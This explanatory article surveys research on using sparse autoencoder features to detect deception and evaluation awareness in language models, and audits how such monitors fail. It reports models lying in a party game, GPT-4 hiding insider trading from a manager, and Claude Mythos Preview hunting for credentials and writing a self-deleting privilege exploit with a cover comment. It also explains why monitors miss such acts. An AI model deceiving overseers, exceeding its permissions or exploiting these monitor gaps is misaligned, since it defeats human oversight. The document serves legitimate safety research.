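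The same confusion arises with other behaviours. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. The researchers suggest that sparse training favours simple cues that accompany reasoning, because reasoning varies too much to fit in a few features. Lies vary a lot too, so features selected by comparing lies with honest answers could have the same problem.

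### Lying in a party game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined deception features while models were lying. The researchers wrote the transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads the Fascist party and wins if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, although each had at most 30 trials and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten.

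The team searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. Since every player in the game has a secret role, this feature might be just as active when a player tells the truth.

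The deception features were also mostly inactive on reports in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid its insider trading from a manager. This suggests that the features miss lies that a text doesn't describe as lies. The result can't show whether they track a model's own deception, because the Gemma model was only reading GPT-4's lies.

To test whether deception features play a causal role in lying, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a version of the game with snails and slugs instead of political parties. They adjusted more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B, including many related to deception, from full suppression to maximum strength. The model, which was secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the method could control a topic. A lie is harder to suppress this way, because an honest player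 could use the same words as a liar who says "I am a snail".

There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the model much less coherent. Maximising a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, which the label doesn't suggest. Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered truthfully, so this feature can apparently contribute to lying even though the model can lie without it.

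The study is preliminary. The researchers instructed the model to play ruthlessly to win, and they accept that this rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. The model may also have represented its answer as a move in a game, which could explain why the deception feature was inactive. But a monitor should also catch an agent that misleads its user because it treats doing so as part of the task.

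### Unlabelled patterns of activity

The same team got a more encouraging result when it ignored the feature labels. It gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, only identified it, or did neither. In plots of the SAE's feature activity, the answers in which the model made the trade formed different clusters from the refusals. The team found similar patterns with an SAE for an 8B model.

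This separates trading from refusing, not lying from honesty. A model can make an illegal trade openly, and in the original experiment GPT-4 deceived its manager later, when reporting to them. In the 8B model, the features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions", "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". An answer that places an order will contain trading terms and order details, so a keyword search might separate the groups too.

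The evidence is also limited to plots, with no recall or false-positive rate on new cases. Some of the plots show only the features that differ most between the groups, and with about 65,000 features and 149 answers, some would differ noticeably by chance. The researchers say the patterns may help assess risk across many cases but aren't yet usable as controls.

### Evaluation awareness and formatting

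Developers would also like a feature that reveals when a model recognises that it is being tested. In June 2026, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for one in the 1-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. They found a probe direction by subtracting the model's average activation on deployment prompts, which resemble ordinary use, from its average on evaluation prompts. They then compared this direction $p$ with each feature's direction $d_i$:

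$$\cos(p, d_i) = \frac{p \cdot d_i}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The best feature reached 0.198, only a little above the 0.12 or so that the closest of 16,000 random directions would typically reach in this model's 1,152-dimensional space.

A dictionary can contain the information a probe uses even if the probe direction has low similarity with every feature. If the probe direction is an equally weighted sum of 25 mutually perpendicular feature directions, its similarity with each is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, yet the 25 features together reproduce it exactly. In that case, no single feature's label would describe evaluation awareness.

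Most of the top features seemed to track formatting. Those closest to the evaluation side of the probe were associated with digits and capital letters, and those on the deployment side with fragments of other scripts. The researchers also ranked features by how much their average strength differed between evaluation and deployment prompts. Their prompts varied the purpose and the format separately, which shows what two of the top-ranked evaluation features were responding to:

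| Type of prompt | Strength of feature 547 | Strength of feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Benchmark format, deployment (formal) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark format, deployment (rewritten) | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Casual format, evaluation | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Casual format, deployment (formal) | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual format, deployment (matched) | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Feature 547 is about as active on casual evaluation prompts as on formal deployment prompts in the same format, and nearly inactive on benchmark questions. Feature 15800 was the only one with an interpretable meaning, which relates to words for "statement" in several languages. It picks out evaluations that look like benchmarks but is almost completely inactive on casual ones, which developers would probably most want to know about.

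Part of the problem may be that a model with 1 billion parameters has no clear concept of evaluation for an SAE to find. Nayan and colleagues tested how well 37 open models could tell evaluations from ordinary use, and those with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, adding the whole evaluation direction at three layers changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. The researchers didn't look for matching features in that model, and they call their SAE analysis exploratory.

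### Features for transgressive actions

Even a feature that influences misconduct can be hard to use as a warning. Anthropic reran the episode in which Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer for credentials it hadn't been given, this time strengthening or weakening a feature for unsafe and risky code. Both changes reduced the searching. When the feature was weakened, the model never considered looking for credentials and tried to complete the task by ordinary means. When it was strengthened, the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

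In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, and a larger one made the model refuse. Anthropic thinks these features represent both an action and a negative judgment of it, so a small increase mostly brings the action to mind, while a large one leads to refusal because of the negative judgment. As evidence, the team compared a feature's direction with directions for emotions and found that the ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, such as disgust and rage. But the similarities were small, with the top three at 0.13.

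A strong reading could therefore come from a model about to misbehave or one about to refuse. Raising the alarm threshold may not filter out the refusals, because they can come with the highest readings. To tell the two apart, a reviewer has to look at what the model did next. These experiments changed the features artificially, so they don't show how often strong natural readings end in refusal.

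Signals that sound harmless can be misleading too. In a related experiment, Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had acted destructively, such as by deleting files without permission, and made it continue from just before that point. Adding directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while directions for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. The team derived these directions from stories about emotions, not from an SAE. Without any intervention, readings for positive emotions also tended to be higher before destructive actions than before harmless continuations. A monitor that tracked only guilt or distress would miss this pattern.

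### An audit of matching features

When a probe or an experiment has revealed a concept's direction, researchers often identify the SAE feature for that concept by looking for the one with the highest cosine similarity to that direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit, showed that such a feature can match the direction almost perfectly and still never be active when the concept is present.

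The audit used a toy model that compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on it, counted a feature as matching a concept if their similarity was at least 0.90, and then presented each concept by itself. In the good SAE, all 22 concepts had a match, but two of the matching features never became active, even though their similarities were 0.9997 and 0.9998. In the poor SAE, 18 concepts had a match, and three of the matching features never became active.

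The toy model had stored some pairs of concepts in opposite directions. Suppose one concept has the direction (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), and the SAE learns a single feature with the direction (1, 0). Researchers commonly ignore the sign when they measure the similarity between directions, so the feature appears to match both concepts perfectly. But the feature activates with a strength of 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. A monitor that relied on this feature to detect the second concept would therefore never raise an alarm.

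The feature can still control the second concept, because subtracting its direction from the activation moves the model towards (−1, 0). For one of the inactive features, this subtraction affected the target concept about 310 times as much as the others. A steering experiment can therefore succeed with a feature that is useless for detection.

All five failures came from opposite pairs like this one, so keeping the sign would have exposed them. The higher figure in the audit's summary, up to 77%, comes from an earlier run with the poor SAE, and most of those features fell short of the 0.90 standard. In a check on a published SAE for GPT-2, only seven of 83 concepts had a match even at a lower standard of 0.5, and one of the seven features was never active, which leaves too few to estimate a rate. In the same check, one feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy,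 cryptography and law, which suggests that the closest feature can be a poor guide to meaning.

### A ladder of tests

Bal arranges the tests as a ladder, from geometric match to causal effect:

| Test | What passing it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare directions | A feature points the same way as the concept | Whether the feature is ever active for the concept |
| Present the concept and record activity | The feature is active when the concept is present | Whether other things activate it too |
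| Remove the feature | The feature contributes specifically to the concept's effect on the output | Whether adding the feature would produce the concept |
| Add the feature | The feature can produce the concept's effect | Whether the feature is active without intervention |

For the removal test, Bal divides the drop in the concept's own output by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means removing the feature affects the other outputs about as much as the concept's own. The median ratio was 134 in the good SAE and 68 in the poor one.

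The levels don't strictly build on one another, since the features for opposite pairs fail the second test but pass the fourth. For a detector, the second test matters most, and it takes almost no effort to run. But it needs to be paired with a test on harmless texts about the same subject, which none of the levels includes. Otherwise, a feature that responds to any mention of deception would pass.

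*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that a feature can be a good detector without having much effect on the model's output. GPT-2 had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with the right name. Munigety trained a small SAE and found features for particular names in the role of recipient. The top ten had an AUROC of 1.00 as detectors, although the test was easy because the negative examples didn't contain the name at all. Removing a single feature only modestly weakened the model's preference for the right name, and even with 15 of them removed, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences.

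When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features remained strongly active, but removing one had less than half the effect it had before. The features most selective for the role they are named for also tended to have the smallest effects, though this could be chance with only ten features. A feature can therefore reliably indicate that a concept is present even when the model mostly relies on something else to produce its answer.

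### Sending cases to review

Bal recommends using features only to route cases to closer review, and only in addition to filtering the model's outputs. No automatic action should depend directly on whether a feature is active. Bal also advises repeating the tests whenever the SAE is retrained, and using each SAE only with the exact version of the model it was tested on.

A toy model is weak evidence for rules about deployed systems, but the main rule, that an inactive feature should not clear a case, makes sense anyway. Sending reviewers the cases a feature flags, in addition to those a filter catches, can't reduce the number of harmful cases caught, but relying on the feature alone can. If an output filter catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and the feature is active on 15, including five that the filter catches, then replacing the filter with the feature reduces the number caught from 80 to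 15. Running the filter only when the feature is active, to save computation, reduces it to five. People can also design inputs that alter feature readings, which is another reason for the rule.

### Larger models, better labels and groups of features

Defenders of SAEs can object that most of these failures come from small open models or small dictionaries, and evidence from Claude Mythos Preview partly supports them. An early version of the model, lacking permission to edit some files, added code to a configuration file that would run with greater privileges. It designed the code to delete itself afterwards, and a comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the deletion. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and features for strategic manipulation were active when it ran the clean-up commands.

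This looks more like a feature tracking the model's own conduct than anything in the party game. However, Anthropic chose the episode because it contained a cover-up, so we can't use it to estimate how often such features stay inactive during other cover-ups or activate during honest work. The model had also called its own plan "sneaky", so some of the activity may reflect that wording rather than the model's conduct. Training an SAE on a frontier model also doesn't guarantee a complete dictionary, since Anthropic's SAE seems to have had no feature for awareness of a grader.

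Another reply is that the labels are wrong and can be corrected. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider this possible, and the feature labelled "linking words" that produced confessions is a good candidate for a new label. To find features that track lying, researchers could compare honest and dishonest answers to the same questions, then test the best candidates on new cases. But this requires labelled examples of lying, which could also train a linear probe, so the SAE would lose its advantage of not needing them. Relabelling also can't help if no single feature tracks the behaviour.

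In that case, a group of features may still detect the behaviour. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers on many SAE features of Gemma 2 27B to detect several types of lie. On most datasets, they did about as well as classifiers trained on raw activations, or slightly worse. Some did better in a setting where deception overlapped with other safety-related signals. The features therefore contained most of the information about lying, even if those named for deception are often inactive. But if a score depends on many features that each carry a small part of the signal, a reviewer may learn little from their labels about why the classifier raised an alarm.
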